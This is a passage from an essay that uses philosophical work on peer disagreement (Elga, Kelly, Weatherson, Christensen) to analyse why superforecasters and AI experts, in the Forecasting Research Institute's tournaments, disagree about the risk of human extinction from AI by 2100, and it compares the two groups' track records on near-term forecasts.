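# The equal weight view and the disagreement between superforecasters and AI experts about AI risk

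## What philosophers say about disagreement between equals

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), in which the median AI expert put the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster at 0.38%.

Superforecasters are generalists with top records in earlier forecasting tournaments, mostly on short-term questions about geopolitics and economics. The AI experts qualified for the XPT through research or professional work on AI risk. Each group has learned that the other disagrees with it. Philosophers have argued since the mid-2000s about how a person should respond to such a discovery, mostly using examples about restaurant bills and horse races.

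The two groups disagree about a *credence*, a person's degree of belief in a claim, given as a probability. An *epistemic peer* is someone you judge, before looking at the disputed question itself, to be as likely as you to get it right. Some philosophers instead define peers as people who know the evidence equally well and match each other in virtues such as intelligence and freedom from bias. That definition is awkward to apply here because superforecasters and AI experts would each do better on different criteria. The first definition at least gives a clear question, which is whether a superforecaster who set aside everything she has worked out about AI and extinction would expect the AI expert to be right in such a dispute as often as she would. If so, she counts the expert as a peer.

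*Conciliationism* is the family of views on which you should become less confident, or move toward a peer's opinion, when you learn that the peer disagrees with you. On a *steadfast view*, you may sometimes keep the credence you had.

### The restaurant case

The standard example comes from Christensen's *Epistemology of Disagreement* (2007). Five friends finish dinner and agree to tip 20% and split the total evenly. Everyone can see the bill. Two of them, who are equally reliable at mental arithmetic, work out the shares in their heads. One becomes highly confident that each person owes $43, and the other becomes just as confident that it's $45.

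Most people who hear the story think the diner who got $43 should stop being confident and take $45 about as seriously as $43. Yet she has learned only that her friend got a different answer, and nothing new about the bill or the tip. If her confidence should drop anyway, then another person's opinion can be a reason to change your mind even without an argument for it.

Kelly (2011), in *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence*, ultimately rejects conciliationism but gives a comparison that makes the conciliationist reaction seem obviously right. Two people each consult a thermometer. The thermometers have been equally reliable in the past, but now one reads 68 degrees and the other 72. It would be silly for either person to stick with a reading because it came from their own thermometer.

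### Elga's rule

"Split the difference" is the slogan. The careful version comes from Elga (2006), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, who calls it the *equal weight view*. Upon finding out that someone disagrees with you, your credence that you are right should equal your prior credence that you would be right, given a disagreement in circumstances like these:

new P(I am right) = prior P(I am right | we disagree, in circumstances C)

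Elga uses "prior" to mean the opinion that remains when you set aside your detailed reasoning about the disputed question and what you know of the other person's reasoning. He compares this to asking what you think of Jennifer Lopez, leaving out whatever you read in the tabloids. "Prior" needn't mean earlier in time, since you may have made up your mind about the question years before you met the person who disputes it.

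The circumstances can include how much coffee each of you drank, how much scratch paper you had and how sure each of you felt, but not the reasoning itself. If they included the reasoning, you would have to solve the disputed problem to apply the rule, and the rule would amount only to the advice to take account of all your evidence, which nobody disputes.

If you expect to be right in half of your disputes with a peer, you should be 50% confident in your answer when the two of you disagree. The rule also applies to people who aren't your peers. Suppose you know that your friend, unlike you, can't think straight in hot weather, and you expect her to be the mistaken one in 80% of hot-weather disputes. Then when you disagree on a hot day, you should be 80% confident that she is mistaken. If you expect to be right in only one in five disputes with an accountant, you should be 20% confident in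 your answer when the accountant rejects it. The same person can also be your peer on arithmetic but much less reliable than you on euthanasia.

Complete deference is at the far end. If you fully trust a weather forecaster who gives a 60% chance of rain, your own credence should be 60%. Elga qualifies this for cases where you know something the forecaster doesn't. Suppose she gives a 5% chance of rain, but you have been secretly seeding the clouds. You should then adopt the number she would give if she knew about the seeding.

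The rule as stated concerns being right or wrong, so it fits poorly when both groups think extinction is unlikely. Elga gives a more general version in a footnote, which says that your credence in the disputed claim should equal your prior credence in it, conditional on what you have learned about how you and the other person evaluated it. A superforecaster would in effect ask what she would believe about extinction if she knew only that someone with her record had said 0.38% and someone with the expert's background had said 3%. Elga says the answer won't always be a plain average, and different pooling rules give different compromises.

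### Counting disagreements

Why accept any of this? Elga's main argument tries to show that the alternative is absurd.

1. You and a friend judge a long series of horse races. You start out thinking that the two of you are equally good at it, and nobody ever tells you which horse won.
2. Suppose you may favor yourself a little, so that whenever the two of you disagree, you should be 70% confident that you called it correctly.
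3. Then every disagreement gives you some evidence that your record is better than hers. Over many disagreements the evidence piles up.
4. So you should end up extremely confident that you are the better judge, and all you did was count how often the two of you differed.
5. That is absurd, so the supposition in step 2 must be false.

Elga doesn't do the calculation, but it is short. If exactly one of you is right each time and the disputes are independent, then after 20 disputes it is about 95% likely that you were right in more than half of them. After 100, it is more than 99.99% likely. Your friend, following the same policy, becomes just as certain that she is the better judge. Any figure above 50% has the same result after enough disputes, and a figure below 50% would let you conclude just as easily that you are the worse judge.

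Elga says the conclusion holds even if you are much better than your friend at judging races, because comparing your verdicts with your friend's gives you no evidence that you are. It would be like testing your color vision by looking at a red wall and noting that it looks red. But the argument depends heavily on nobody announcing the winners. Once results come in, you have a track record to go on, and two people who began as peers may not remain peers.

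### Independence

Elga's argument already contains a principle that conciliationists call *Independence*, which says that you must judge the other party's reliability without relying on your own reasoning about the disputed question. Without it, the diner who calculated $43 could reason that since the share is $43, her friend, who said $45, made a mistake and can be ignored. Her friend could dismiss her answer in the same way. If this reasoning were allowed, anyone could stop treating a peer as a peer as soon as they disagreed, and conciliationism would never apply.

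The principle runs into a problem when the other person's answer is absurd. In a second version of the restaurant case, the friend says the share is $450, which is more than the whole bill. Christensen and Elga agree that you don't have to change your answer, but it is hard to explain why if you have to set your own arithmetic aside.

Elga replies that the absurdity of your friend's answer counts as one of the circumstances of the disagreement. Before dinner you would have guessed that if you ever found her answer insane, the mistake would probably be hers, so the rule lets you trust your own answer more. But Elga accepts that your chance of being right is back to 50% if your friend finds your answer just as insane and each of you has had to back down in about half of past disputes of this kind. Christensen points to common-sense checking, since you know that you checked your answer against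 the total and your friend probably didn't check hers.

Bogardus (2009), in *A Vindication of the Equal-Weight View*, defends the same view but finds both answers inadequate. You know that you did the check because you remember your own reasoning, which Independence was supposed to stop you from using. And $450 is wrong however strongly your friend feels about $43. Bogardus thinks that a person can sometimes "just see" that something is true, which is different from getting a report from one's faculties, as one gets a reading from a thermometer. You can just see that a share can't exceed the bill, but not that it's $43.

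*More Hope for Conciliationism*, a more recent defense by Justin, takes up a harder case, modeled on one of Kelly's. Max, an editor who is normally reliable on common historical knowledge, tells his colleague Rory that the Black Death never happened. Rory would naturally dismiss him because of the enormous amount of evidence that it did, but Independence seems to rule that reason out. Justin narrows the principle so that Rory has to set aside only the reasoning that the disagreement calls into question. She and Max are peers on common knowledge, but she has also just read a long magazine article about the plague, and she may use that. This solution no longer works if Max has read the article too, a problem that Justin admits and leaves open. Independence is most convincing in close calls like $43 against $45, where neither side has much evidence beyond having done the sum.

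### Kelly's first reply: whoever read the evidence correctly may stay put

Thomas Kelly has given two different answers to conciliationism. The first, which Elga named the right-reasons view, is in *The epistemic significance of disagreement* (Kelly 2006, usually cited by philosophers as 2005). Suppose two people study the same evidence and reach opposite conclusions. Their positions seem symmetrical to them because each thinks the other has made a mistake, but they aren't, because at most one of them has read the evidence correctly. In Kelly's view, that person may keep their conclusion, while the other should change theirs and should have done so before they ever spoke.

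Elga replies by returning to the horse race example. Even if you are the one who reads evidence well, your friend's repeated disagreement with you doesn't show this. If you concluded it from the disagreement alone, you would be right only by luck.

A more damaging reply came from Kelly a few years later. In his example, a mathematician working alone finds a genuine proof of a famous conjecture. She shows it to a colleague she respects, who examines it carefully and declares it unsound. Other colleagues, each working separately, reach the same verdict, until the whole profession has rejected the proof. It would then be unreasonable for her to remain practically certain of it, even though it is sound. But if she may ignore the first colleague completely, she is just as sure when she consults the second, and may ignore that one too, and so on through the whole profession. So even the first objection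 has to count for something. Kelly says that giving it no weight means treating it as certain that the colleague made the mistake, and she isn't entitled to that certainty even when it's true. Kelly, the best-known defender of the strongest version of the right-reasons view, therefore gave that version up.

### Kelly's second reply: the evidence and the opinions both count

In his later essay, first published in 2010, Kelly still rejects conciliationism and defends what he calls the *total evidence view*. Say two people share a body of evidence E about some hypothesis. One has a credence of 0.8 and the other 0.2, and E in fact supports 0.2. After comparing notes, they have E and the two opinions to go on. On the equal weight view, both should move to 0.5 whatever E was, which Kelly finds very strange. On the total evidence view, the two opinions pull the reasonable credence toward the middle,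 but E still counts, so that credence ends up between 0.2 and 0.5.

Kelly has another example that is harder to dismiss. Two peers badly misread evidence that supports a credence of 0.3, one arriving at 0.7 and the other at 0.9. They split the difference and settle on 0.8. On the equal weight view, 0.8 is now the reasonable credence for them to hold, even though it comes from averaging two mistakes. Kelly also asks why opinions should get such special treatment. A forecaster's opinion is evidence of rain because it is a reliable sign of rain, just as red litmus paper is a reliable sign of acid. A defender of the equal weight view would have to explain why peers' opinions should completely override the original evidence.

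Peers' opinions count for more when there are more of them, and with enough peers they outweigh the original evidence. Kelly's view and Elga's then have practically the same implications. But this holds only if the peers reached their views separately, since a hundred students who believe something because their teacher believes it add little to the teacher's opinion. Kelly borrows an example from the philosopher G. A. Cohen, who noticed that nearly all the people of his generation who had studied at Oxford accepted a distinction between two kinds of truth, while most of those who had studied at Harvard rejected it.

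Kelly denies that any fixed figure, 70% or otherwise, applies to every dispute. The evidence will sometimes favor you and sometimes your friend. Kelly also thinks that disagreements can show you that someone isn't your peer. Suppose a classmate impresses you at the first meeting of a seminar, then spends the rest of the term giving flimsy arguments and dodging objections. By the end you think less of his judgment, and you may well be right to. The main difference between Kelly and Elga is that Elga's view doesn't allow your own reading of the disputed cases to count as evidence about which of you has better judgment, while Kelly thinks it sometimes should.

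Conciliationists have several ways to answer the total evidence view. Weatherson (2013), who opposes conciliationism, goes through three of them in *Disagreements, Philosophical and Otherwise*. The first, from Christensen, is that you shouldn't count your own opinion as a further reason for what you already believe. That seems correct, but you still have to weigh E against your peer's opinion, and nothing guarantees that the two balance. The second is that your peer's dissent might cancel the support that E gave you. But if E consists of the opinions of a million other smart people, one dissenter doesn't cancel them.

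Weatherson thinks the third answer is the most promising. On this answer, your judgment replaces the evidence because it already reflects it, so counting both would count the evidence twice. Similarly, a detective who knows that the suspect was at the scene learns nothing more from a witness who saw him nearby. But Weatherson objects that the replacement doesn't obviously stop there. You would presumably form a new judgment based on the first, the new judgment would replace the first in turn, and before long no evidence would be left. The conciliationist needs a reason to stop after the first step.

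That is a gap in the theory. The total evidence view has a more practical shortcoming, because a person who misread the evidence will usually think she read it well. Kelly concedes that it can be very hard for her to tell whether she did. Elga's rule at least gives her something she can apply during an argument.

### The self-defeat objection

Kelly and Weatherson are capable, well-informed philosophers who reject conciliationism, so by its own standard conciliationists should doubt it. Christensen acknowledged this in an interview with 3:16 AM. He said that other epistemologists' dissent had made him significantly less confident in the view, but added, "I'm a bit more confident in Conciliationism than Conciliationism says I should be." Such disagreement is less of a problem for steadfast philosophers. Kelly admitted to finding it somewhat unsettling that so many people disagreed with him,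 but thought the feeling would go away if he were more rational.

Weatherson uses a numerical example to argue that the equal weight view can undermine itself. Apollo and Telemachus are wondering whether a baseball star will play that evening. Apollo's credence is 0.7, which is what the evidence supports, and Telemachus's is 0.3. Apollo accepts the equal weight view, so he moves to 0.5. But of the four friends in the story, two accept that view and two hold the right-reasons view, on which Apollo should have stayed at 0.7. By his own rule, Apollo's credence in the equal weight view should therefore be only 0.5. Someone evenly split between a theory on which the right credence is 0.5 and one on which it is 0.7 should presumably settle on 0.6. So the equal weight view requires Apollo to move to 0.5 but also gives him a reason not to.

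Weatherson thinks that if Apollo accepts 0.6, his credence in the equal weight view will fall toward zero. The two dissenters don't accept the view, so they see no reason to raise their credence in it above zero. Apollo now disagrees with them about how to respond to the first disagreement, and splitting the difference again lowers his credence in the view to 0.25. Each further round lowers it more.

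In 2010 Elga replied that people should defer to peers about ordinary questions, but not about the right response to disagreement. Weatherson thinks this is backwards. Suppose everyone knows that a basket holds two apples, two oranges and no other fruit. One person says it holds four pieces of fruit and another says five, and two onlookers disagree about whether the first person should move toward the second's answer. Elga's proposal requires the first person to defer somewhat but lets the onlookers hold firm on a difficult question of philosophy, even though the first person has a better claim to hold firm than they do.

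Bogardus suggests that a person who thinks hard enough can just see that the equal weight view is true, the way she sees that her share isn't $450. If so, opponents who don't see it are missing something, and she needn't treat them as peers on this question. This is hard to believe, since Kelly agrees that the view can look almost trivially true but still thinks it's false.

Jonathan Dixon's *No hope for conciliationism* revived the objection in 2024. It targets a version of conciliationism on which peers who disagree about a claim should suspend belief in it. Since peers disagree about conciliationism, they should suspend belief in that too, and any argument that rescues it will almost certainly rest on some premise that other peers dispute. Justin answers by using credences instead of suspension of belief. If most peers think well of the view and only a few reject it strongly, the combined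 credence could remain fairly high. For instance, eight philosophers at 0.8 and two at 0.1 average 0.66.

That is a fair answer to Dixon, but it makes the view depend on a count of philosophers, and Justin claims only that a favorable count is possible. It doesn't answer Weatherson, whose argument requires only a credence below 1. If Apollo gave 0.66 credence to the equal weight view and the rest to the right-reasons view, he would end up at about 0.57, and the slide could start again from there. If he stopped at that point, he would still have moved about two-thirds as far toward Telemachus as a conciliationist with no doubts.

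## What happened when the two groups argued

In the XPT, superforecasters and experts worked in mixed teams and could earn money by changing each other's minds. The tournament ran from June to October 2022 and had 169 participants. Bridget Williams, who wrote up some of the results with the Forecasting Research Institute, counts 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. Many of the experts specialized in threats other than AI, such as nuclear war and pandemics, and only 29 AI experts estimated the risk of extinction caused by AI.

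Over four stages, participants made their own forecasts, discussed them in teams and revised them. Each team also summarized its members' main arguments. The call for volunteers, *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, asked for explanations that would persuade others to change their views "in the right direction".

Paying people for accuracy is simple when a question will have an answer in two or three years. For questions about 2050 or 2100, the institute used *reciprocal scoring*, which rewards forecasters for predicting other forecasters' answers. Participants could also earn bonuses for persuasive explanations.

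Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, give the median forecasts for AI:

| Outcome caused by AI by 2100 | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe (more than 10% of humanity dies) | 2.13% | 12% |
| Extinction (including a population below 5,000) | 0.38% | 3% |

The experts' estimate was about six times the superforecasters' for catastrophe and eight times for extinction. In percentage points, the groups were further apart on AI than on any other risk, and closest on nuclear war. People who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high estimates for nuclear weapons and engineered diseases, so some of the gap may come from the experts being more pessimistic in general.

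Few participants, even among the most active, changed their minds during months of discussion, as the Forecasting Research Institute reported in *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*.

### Why this is puzzling

In a later journal article, *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, the organizers (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) say the result would be puzzling if the participants were Bayesian agents, meaning people who start with a probability and revise it by the rules of probability as evidence comes in. It would be puzzling because of a theorem by the mathematician Robert Aumann, which *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* summarizes. According to the theorem, two rational people must have the same current probabilities if they began with the same probabilities (the same *priors*) and if their current probabilities and their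 rationality are common knowledge. Something is common knowledge when both people know it, both know that the other knows it, and so on.

This can happen even if neither person reveals any evidence. For example, two engineers might both start out 20% confident that a bridge is unsafe, which is odds of 1 to 4. Each then reads a different test report. The first goes up to 50% and the second down to 11%, and they tell each other only these numbers.

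The second engineer can now work backwards. A rational colleague who started at 20% would reach 50% only if her report was four times as likely to come from an unsafe bridge as from a safe one. The first engineer can work out in the same way that her colleague's report was half as likely to come from an unsafe bridge. If the two tests were independent, both engineers should apply both factors to the odds they started with:

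1/4 × 4 × 1/2 = 1/2

Both of them end up at odds of 1 to 2, a probability of 33%. With messier evidence, they might have to exchange numbers several times.

The calculation works only because each engineer knows where the other started. *The Unilateralist's Curse* calls identical priors the most doubtful assumption in practice, and it is very doubtful here. In the institute's later study, the skeptics tended to start from the view that the world usually changes slowly, while the people who worried about AI started from the fact that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often wiped out less intelligent ones. If you don't share someone's starting point, their 3% may reflect that starting point more than any evidence you lack.

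Common knowledge is also doubtful, because XPT participants mostly knew each other as usernames in a comment thread and couldn't be sure that everyone's stated number was sincere or carefully reasoned. So Aumann's theorem doesn't show that anyone in the XPT was irrational. It also doesn't settle whether you may trust your own prior over that of someone you consider a peer, which is closer to what Elga and Kelly disagree about.

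Karger and colleagues suggest a less flattering explanation, that participants had limited rationality and looked for evidence that confirmed their views. They would have done this more freely when a wrong forecast was less likely to embarrass them, as with forecasts about 2100, which they didn't expect to live to see scored. In support, the article reports that strong believers in AI risk made especially extreme forecasts for the long run but not the short run, and overestimated how high other people's long-run forecasts would be.

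That pattern fits the explanation, but it could also arise without any bias, since someone who sincerely thinks that AI will become dangerous in a few decades will also give ordinary short-run forecasts and extreme long-run ones. Overestimating other people's worry is better evidence of a bias, though it could come from spending time with people who agree with you. Peter McCluskey, a participant whom Rosenberg and colleagues quote, admitted that he had "mostly forgot the existence of smart people" who thought recent AI progress was mostly hype, and hadn't prepared an answer to them. Both findings are about the worried side, so they don't explain why the superforecasters didn't change their minds.

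### Problems with the tournament

The makeup of the expert group may also explain part of the result. About 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Effective altruists try to work out how to do the most good, and many of them consider AI one of the greatest threats to humanity. The organizers had posted their call for volunteers on the movement's forum. The experts' 3% median may therefore be higher than the median among AI researchers in general. This would explain the size of the gap better than the lack of movement, but people who have already heard the arguments for AI risk many times, and have friends who accept them, are probably harder to persuade.

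Another problem is that 51% of the experts dropped out before the end, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. It is hard to say which way this skews the results. If the experts who left were the less committed ones, the discussion lost the people most likely to change their minds. One commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement guessed that the experts who took part at all were unusually open to strange ideas, and so to the idea of extinction by AI, but nobody tested this. A participant in the same thread thought dropout had contributed to the deadlock but other causes mattered more.

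The estimates may be less reliable than they look. College graduates surveyed by the institute gave estimates of extinction risk about a million times lower when asked for odds, with examples of very rare events, than when asked for a percentage. This looks like *anchoring*, the tendency to stay close to numbers one has just seen. The tournament's background material on AI listed seven earlier estimates, four of them exactly 5%.

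An employee of the institute, replying in a personal capacity, thought the effect would be smaller in the tournament because the experts had already formed views and superforecasters are used to probabilities. That is plausible, but an effect a thousand times smaller than the public's would still be a factor of a thousand. Anchoring on 5% can't be the whole explanation, since the superforecasters read the same material and ended up far below that figure. But if two people both mean "possible but very unlikely" and one writes 0.1% while the other writes 2%, arguing about AI won't close the gap between their numbers.

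The quality of the discussion may also have been limited. Participants had 59 questions to get through, and the organizers asked them to concentrate on at least 15. In the comments on the announcement, one participant said that feedback usually took more than a week to arrive, by which time they had forgotten most of the details. Their team was about a dozen mostly anonymous usernames. Another kept wanting to set up calls and doubted that comment threads were adequate. The blogger Scott Alexander argued that a couple of months of discussion, alongside a dozen other questions, probably wasn't enough for even a smart person to absorb the case for AI risk.

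### The second attempt

In April and May 2023 the institute tried again with fewer people and one topic. It used an *adversarial collaboration*, in which people who disagree have to state each other's positions fairly and look for evidence that would change their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues recruited 11 skeptics (nine superforecasters and two domain experts), who had all put the probability of AI extinction below 1% in the XPT. The 11 "concerned" participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject well, and the organizers expected them to put it above 10%. To recruit this group, they started with recommendations from staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the study.

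The study lasted eight weeks. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on it, and the median concerned participant spent 31. The organizers asked the skeptics to read Holden Karnofsky's long series of essays on why this could be the most important century in history. Most of the skeptics also attended question sessions with AI risk experts, including one from DeepMind. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other side, usually with a moderator, and the two had to summarize each other's views.

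The two groups forecast whether AI would cause an "existential catastrophe" by 2100. The term meant extinction or a collapse in which, for at least a million years, the population stayed below one million or the world economy stayed below $1 trillion a year.

| | Median at start | Median at end | Mean at start | Mean at end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skeptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.54% | 0.46% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 28.4% | 23.8% |

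Among the skeptics, five people raised their forecasts, four lowered them, and one corrected a typo. On the concerned side, six people lowered their forecasts and nobody raised theirs, but very little of that group's drop from 25% to 20% seems to have come from the skeptics' arguments. GPT-4 had just come out, and three of the six said they were encouraged by how seriously governments and the public were taking AI risk. One had reconsidered how often other species went extinct after humans appeared. Another had shifted some probability from catastrophe to a takeover by AI, and the last gave no reason.

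Both groups could state the other side's main arguments, so the deadlock wasn't simply due to ignorance of them. At the end, Rosenberg and colleagues asked everyone for the three best arguments on each side. The concerned participants listed the skeptics' arguments that extinction would require many things to go wrong, that killing everyone is hard, and that the case for AI risk is mostly theoretical. The skeptics correctly listed the other side's arguments about the difficulty of making AI systems safe, the speed of recent progress, and commercial pressure to be careless.

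The report calls this "moderate evidence" in its summary and "strong evidence" in its conclusion. "Moderate" seems right, because the researchers compared the lists themselves and a person can repeat an argument without appreciating how strong it is. Some participants also complained that the other side still misunderstood them. But the discussion was much more serious than in the XPT, and it makes Alexander's explanation considerably weaker.

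The recruitment also made agreement less likely. The skeptics came from the XPT, so they had already argued about AI risk and still put it below 1%. The organizers picked the concerned participants because they expected them to give high estimates. A study that leaves out everyone in the middle will find fewer people who are willing to change their minds. But people are stubborn about other subjects too. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, a survey of scholars who had taken part in such projects, found that about 34% reported some change of belief, 24% reported none, and the remaining 41% or so said it was "complicated".

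### What would change their minds

Participants and organizers came up with about 250 ideas for "cruxes", questions whose answers would shift people's forecasts of catastrophe. Almost all the cruxes they developed would have an answer by 2030. For each one, participants estimated how likely the event was and how likely they would consider catastrophe if that event happened.

The best question for narrowing the gap was whether METR, which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would conclude by 2030 that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Rosenberg and colleagues expected the answer to close about 5% of the gap between a typical pair of opponents, or roughly one percentage point out of 22.7.

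Most of that point would come from the concerned group becoming less worried if the answer was no, with their median falling from 25% to about 23%. A yes would raise the skeptics' median tenfold, to 1%, but they gave a yes only a 1% chance. The pair that Rosenberg and colleagues use as their example would be further apart after a yes, because the concerned member's forecast would rise by about eight percentage points and the skeptic's would barely change.

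The 5% figure sounds worse than it is, because probability theory limits how much anyone can expect to change their mind. Your current credence has to equal the average of the credences you might have later, weighted by how likely you think each one is. So a skeptic at 0.1% can't consistently think there is more than a 10% chance that she will be above 1% in 2030. If she did, her credence should already be higher than 0.1%. The skeptics couldn't have expected any question to bring them most of the way to 20%, however well the organizers had chosen it.

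The groups did disagree about the near future. The median concerned participant gave the METR question a 25% chance of a yes, against the skeptics' 1%, and gave mandatory testing of AI models before release an 80% chance, against 10%. But settling any one of these questions would leave most of their disagreement about 2100 unresolved. Whether AI would speed up American economic growth by 2030 made no difference to the median participant in either group. Ten participants said that world economic growth of more than 15% in some year before 2070 would make catastrophe more likely, and eight said less likely, with people from both groups on each side. Some thought such growth would mean that AI was powerful enough to be dangerous, while others thought it would mean that people had learned to control it.

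### The next thousand years

The two groups agreed much more about the distant future. Rosenberg and colleagues asked about a wider set of bad outcomes from AI, which included extinction, the loss of half the population, and a fall in average well-being below 4 on a 10-point scale. Over the next thousand years, the median skeptic put the chance of at least one of these at 30% and the median concerned participant at 40%. They disagreed about when it would happen:

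| Period | Skeptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 7.6% | 35% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 12% | 3% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 20% | 1% |

(These are separate medians, so they don't add up exactly to the totals.)

Both groups also thought that by 2100 AI would probably outperform humans at more than 95% of economically relevant mental work (the skeptics gave this a 90% chance and the concerned group 88%). But the median concerned participant expected that in 2045 AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future, while the median skeptic said 2450. Skeptics expected a long delay because the last few percent of tasks might be the hardest to automate and because robots were progressing slowly. They also thought people might decide not to use powerful AI widely.

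This makes the skeptics look less complacent than 0.12% suggests, and several of them said they considered even a 1% risk of extinction very high. But the groups agreed partly because the question had changed. The thousand-year figures include misery and mass death as well as extinction, and on extinction before 2100 the groups were as far apart as before. The median concerned participant gave a 12% chance that AI would deliberately wipe out humanity by then, and the median skeptic gave 0.02%. The medians were also far apart, at 32% and 1%, on whether AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100, so the groups weren't just disagreeing about whether a few people in remote places would survive. There is also no evidence that anyone can forecast a thousand years ahead, so the thousand-year figures of 30% and 40% are best read as expressions of unease.

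### Different starting points

The two groups expect similar technology by 2100 and understand each other's arguments, but they are still far apart on AI risk. Rosenberg and colleagues think that much of this gap comes from disagreements that go beyond AI. Everyone accepted that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, but they couldn't agree on which claim was extraordinary. The skeptics thought it was the claim that a species hundreds of thousands of years old would die out within decades, while the concerned group thought it was the claim that humans would carry on safely alongside something smarter than they are.

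A concerned participant with the alias Teshi described the difference as one between "default-success" and "default-failure". Skeptics list the things that would have to go wrong for humanity to die out, while concerned participants list the things that would have to go right for humanity to survive. Both then multiply the probabilities. With five independent steps at 50% each, the first method gives about a 3% chance of extinction and the second gives about a 3% chance of survival. The arithmetic is correct in both cases, but it doesn't establish which list to use.

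The groups also trusted different kinds of evidence. Skeptics doubted long theoretical arguments about AI and wanted evidence of real systems behaving dangerously. The concerned group thought waiting for precedents made little sense when the technology had none.

Each group mostly trusted its own people, too. For the skeptics, the most informative question was whether superforecasters would become more worried by 2030. For the concerned group, one of the most informative was whether at least three of five well-known AI safety researchers would halve their estimates of the risk. If that happened, the median concerned participant's forecast would drop to 6%. Of the nine skeptics who answered that question, seven said it wouldn't change their forecasts at all. One of them, Gus, said of the researchers, "They seem to think very differently to me".

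In Elga's terms, these skeptics don't regard the safety researchers as peers on this question. Whether that is legitimate depends on their reasons. They violate Independence if they distrust the researchers only because they think the researchers are wrong about AI. They can distrust them without violating Independence on the grounds that people who rely on long theoretical arguments have a poor forecasting record, but only if the record is in fact poor.

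## Which group has forecast AI better

Each side can use past forecasts to judge the other without relying on its own view of AI risk. If both sides predicted how well AI would do on a mathematics exam, a skeptic of AI risk can check the result to see who came closer, and so can an expert who suspects that superforecasters don't understand the technology. The XPT's organizers included short-range questions partly to find out whether accurate forecasters held any particular view of the long-range risks.

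### The first 38 questions

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers, on AI, nuclear and biological weapons, renewable energy and carbon capture. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2025) reports that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. The institute's shorter account of the same results, *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, puts the gap between the most and least accurate groups at 0.18 standard deviations, which could be due to chance. Educated members of the public did far worse, at about the 3rd percentile of the tournament's participants.

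Neither group did especially well, though. Individual forecasters did worse than they would have by extending the current trend, and no better than a rule that nothing would change. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate, but even it didn't beat the trend. Many questions were about rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. Such questions favor cautious forecasts, so both rules did well.

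It didn't pay on AI. The institute reports the probability that each group gave to what AI in fact achieved on three benchmarks (standard tests for comparing AI systems) and at the International Mathematical Olympiad:

| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% | 2.3 |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% | 3.5 |
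| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% | 2.2 |
| Olympiad gold, reached in July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% | 3.7 |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% | |

Both groups expected slower progress than there was, and the superforecasters were further off every time.

Experts may have forecast AI better because they expect a lot from the technology in their own field and AI happened to move fast, rather than because they have special insight into it. On climate technology, experts also expected more progress than superforecasters did, but were less accurate. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that take carbon dioxide out of the air captured 10,000 tons that year, while superforecasters had expected 320,000 and experts 600,000.

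The Olympiad question also makes the experts look slightly better than it should. Participants forecast the year AI would win gold, so the question has an answer now only because AI won gold so early. If progress had been slow, the question would still be open, and the superforecasters would not yet have credit for their forecasts.

### How much the AI results count

Someone who has no idea which group understands AI progress better might start by giving each group's view a 50% chance of being the right one. If an outcome was twice as likely under one view as under the other, seeing it happen should double the odds in favor of that view. The illustrative calculation that follows is not the institute's.

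If the four outcomes are independent, the ratios multiply:

2.3 × 3.5 × 2.2 × 3.7 ≈ 65

If the four outcomes were independent, the odds would be 65 to 1 in the experts' favor, or about 98%. They aren't, because they all came from the same rapid improvement in language models, and a forecaster who didn't see it coming would have missed all four. If they amount to one surprise about AI progress, they should count once, at the typical ratio. That ratio is the fourth root of 65, or about 2.8, which turns 50–50 into roughly 74–26. The right ratio is somewhere between 2.8 and 65, and probably much closer to 2.8.

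The ratios compare forecasts of what AI can do, so it would be a mistake to multiply anyone's odds of extinction by 2.8, let alone by 65. Someone could be right about AI's capabilities and wrong about whether such AI would kill everyone, and most of the gap on extinction remains when both groups assume that AI becomes very capable.

After the XPT, the organizers asked participants to suppose that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could cheaply replace all human labor, arrived by 2070. Among those who answered, the superforecasters' median forecast for extinction by AI before 2100 had been 0.225%, and the AI experts' had been 2%. With AGI assumed, the medians for human extinction rose to 1% and 6%. The experts' median was about nine times the superforecasters' before the assumption and six times with it.

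A pilot survey that METR ran with the institute in 2025 shows the same thing more starkly. Eight experts and ten superforecasters estimated the chance that AI progress would triple in speed before 2029, meaning that some two-year period would see as much growth in "effective compute" (computing power combined with better algorithms) as the six years from 2018 to 2024. The experts' median was 20% and the superforecasters' was 8%. When they assumed that AI had already outdone human researchers on month-long projects, the medians were close, at 20.5% and 18%.

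But participants also forecast four extreme events, such as world energy consumption doubling or halving within a year. The experts' medians were above 18% for all four, and the superforecasters' were below 0.5%. Assuming a threefold or tenfold acceleration didn't close that gap. METR calls the results only suggestive, which is fair, since there were only 18 participants and some of them disagreed by several orders of magnitude.

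The institute sorted participants into four groups by their accuracy on the 38 questions and found no consistent link between accuracy and views on the risks by 2100. This is a weak test of insight into AI because many of the questions were about other things. Still, the XPT does not support discounting the AI experts as poor forecasters, since they were about as accurate as the superforecasters overall and more accurate on the AI outcomes.

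### Predicting other forecasters

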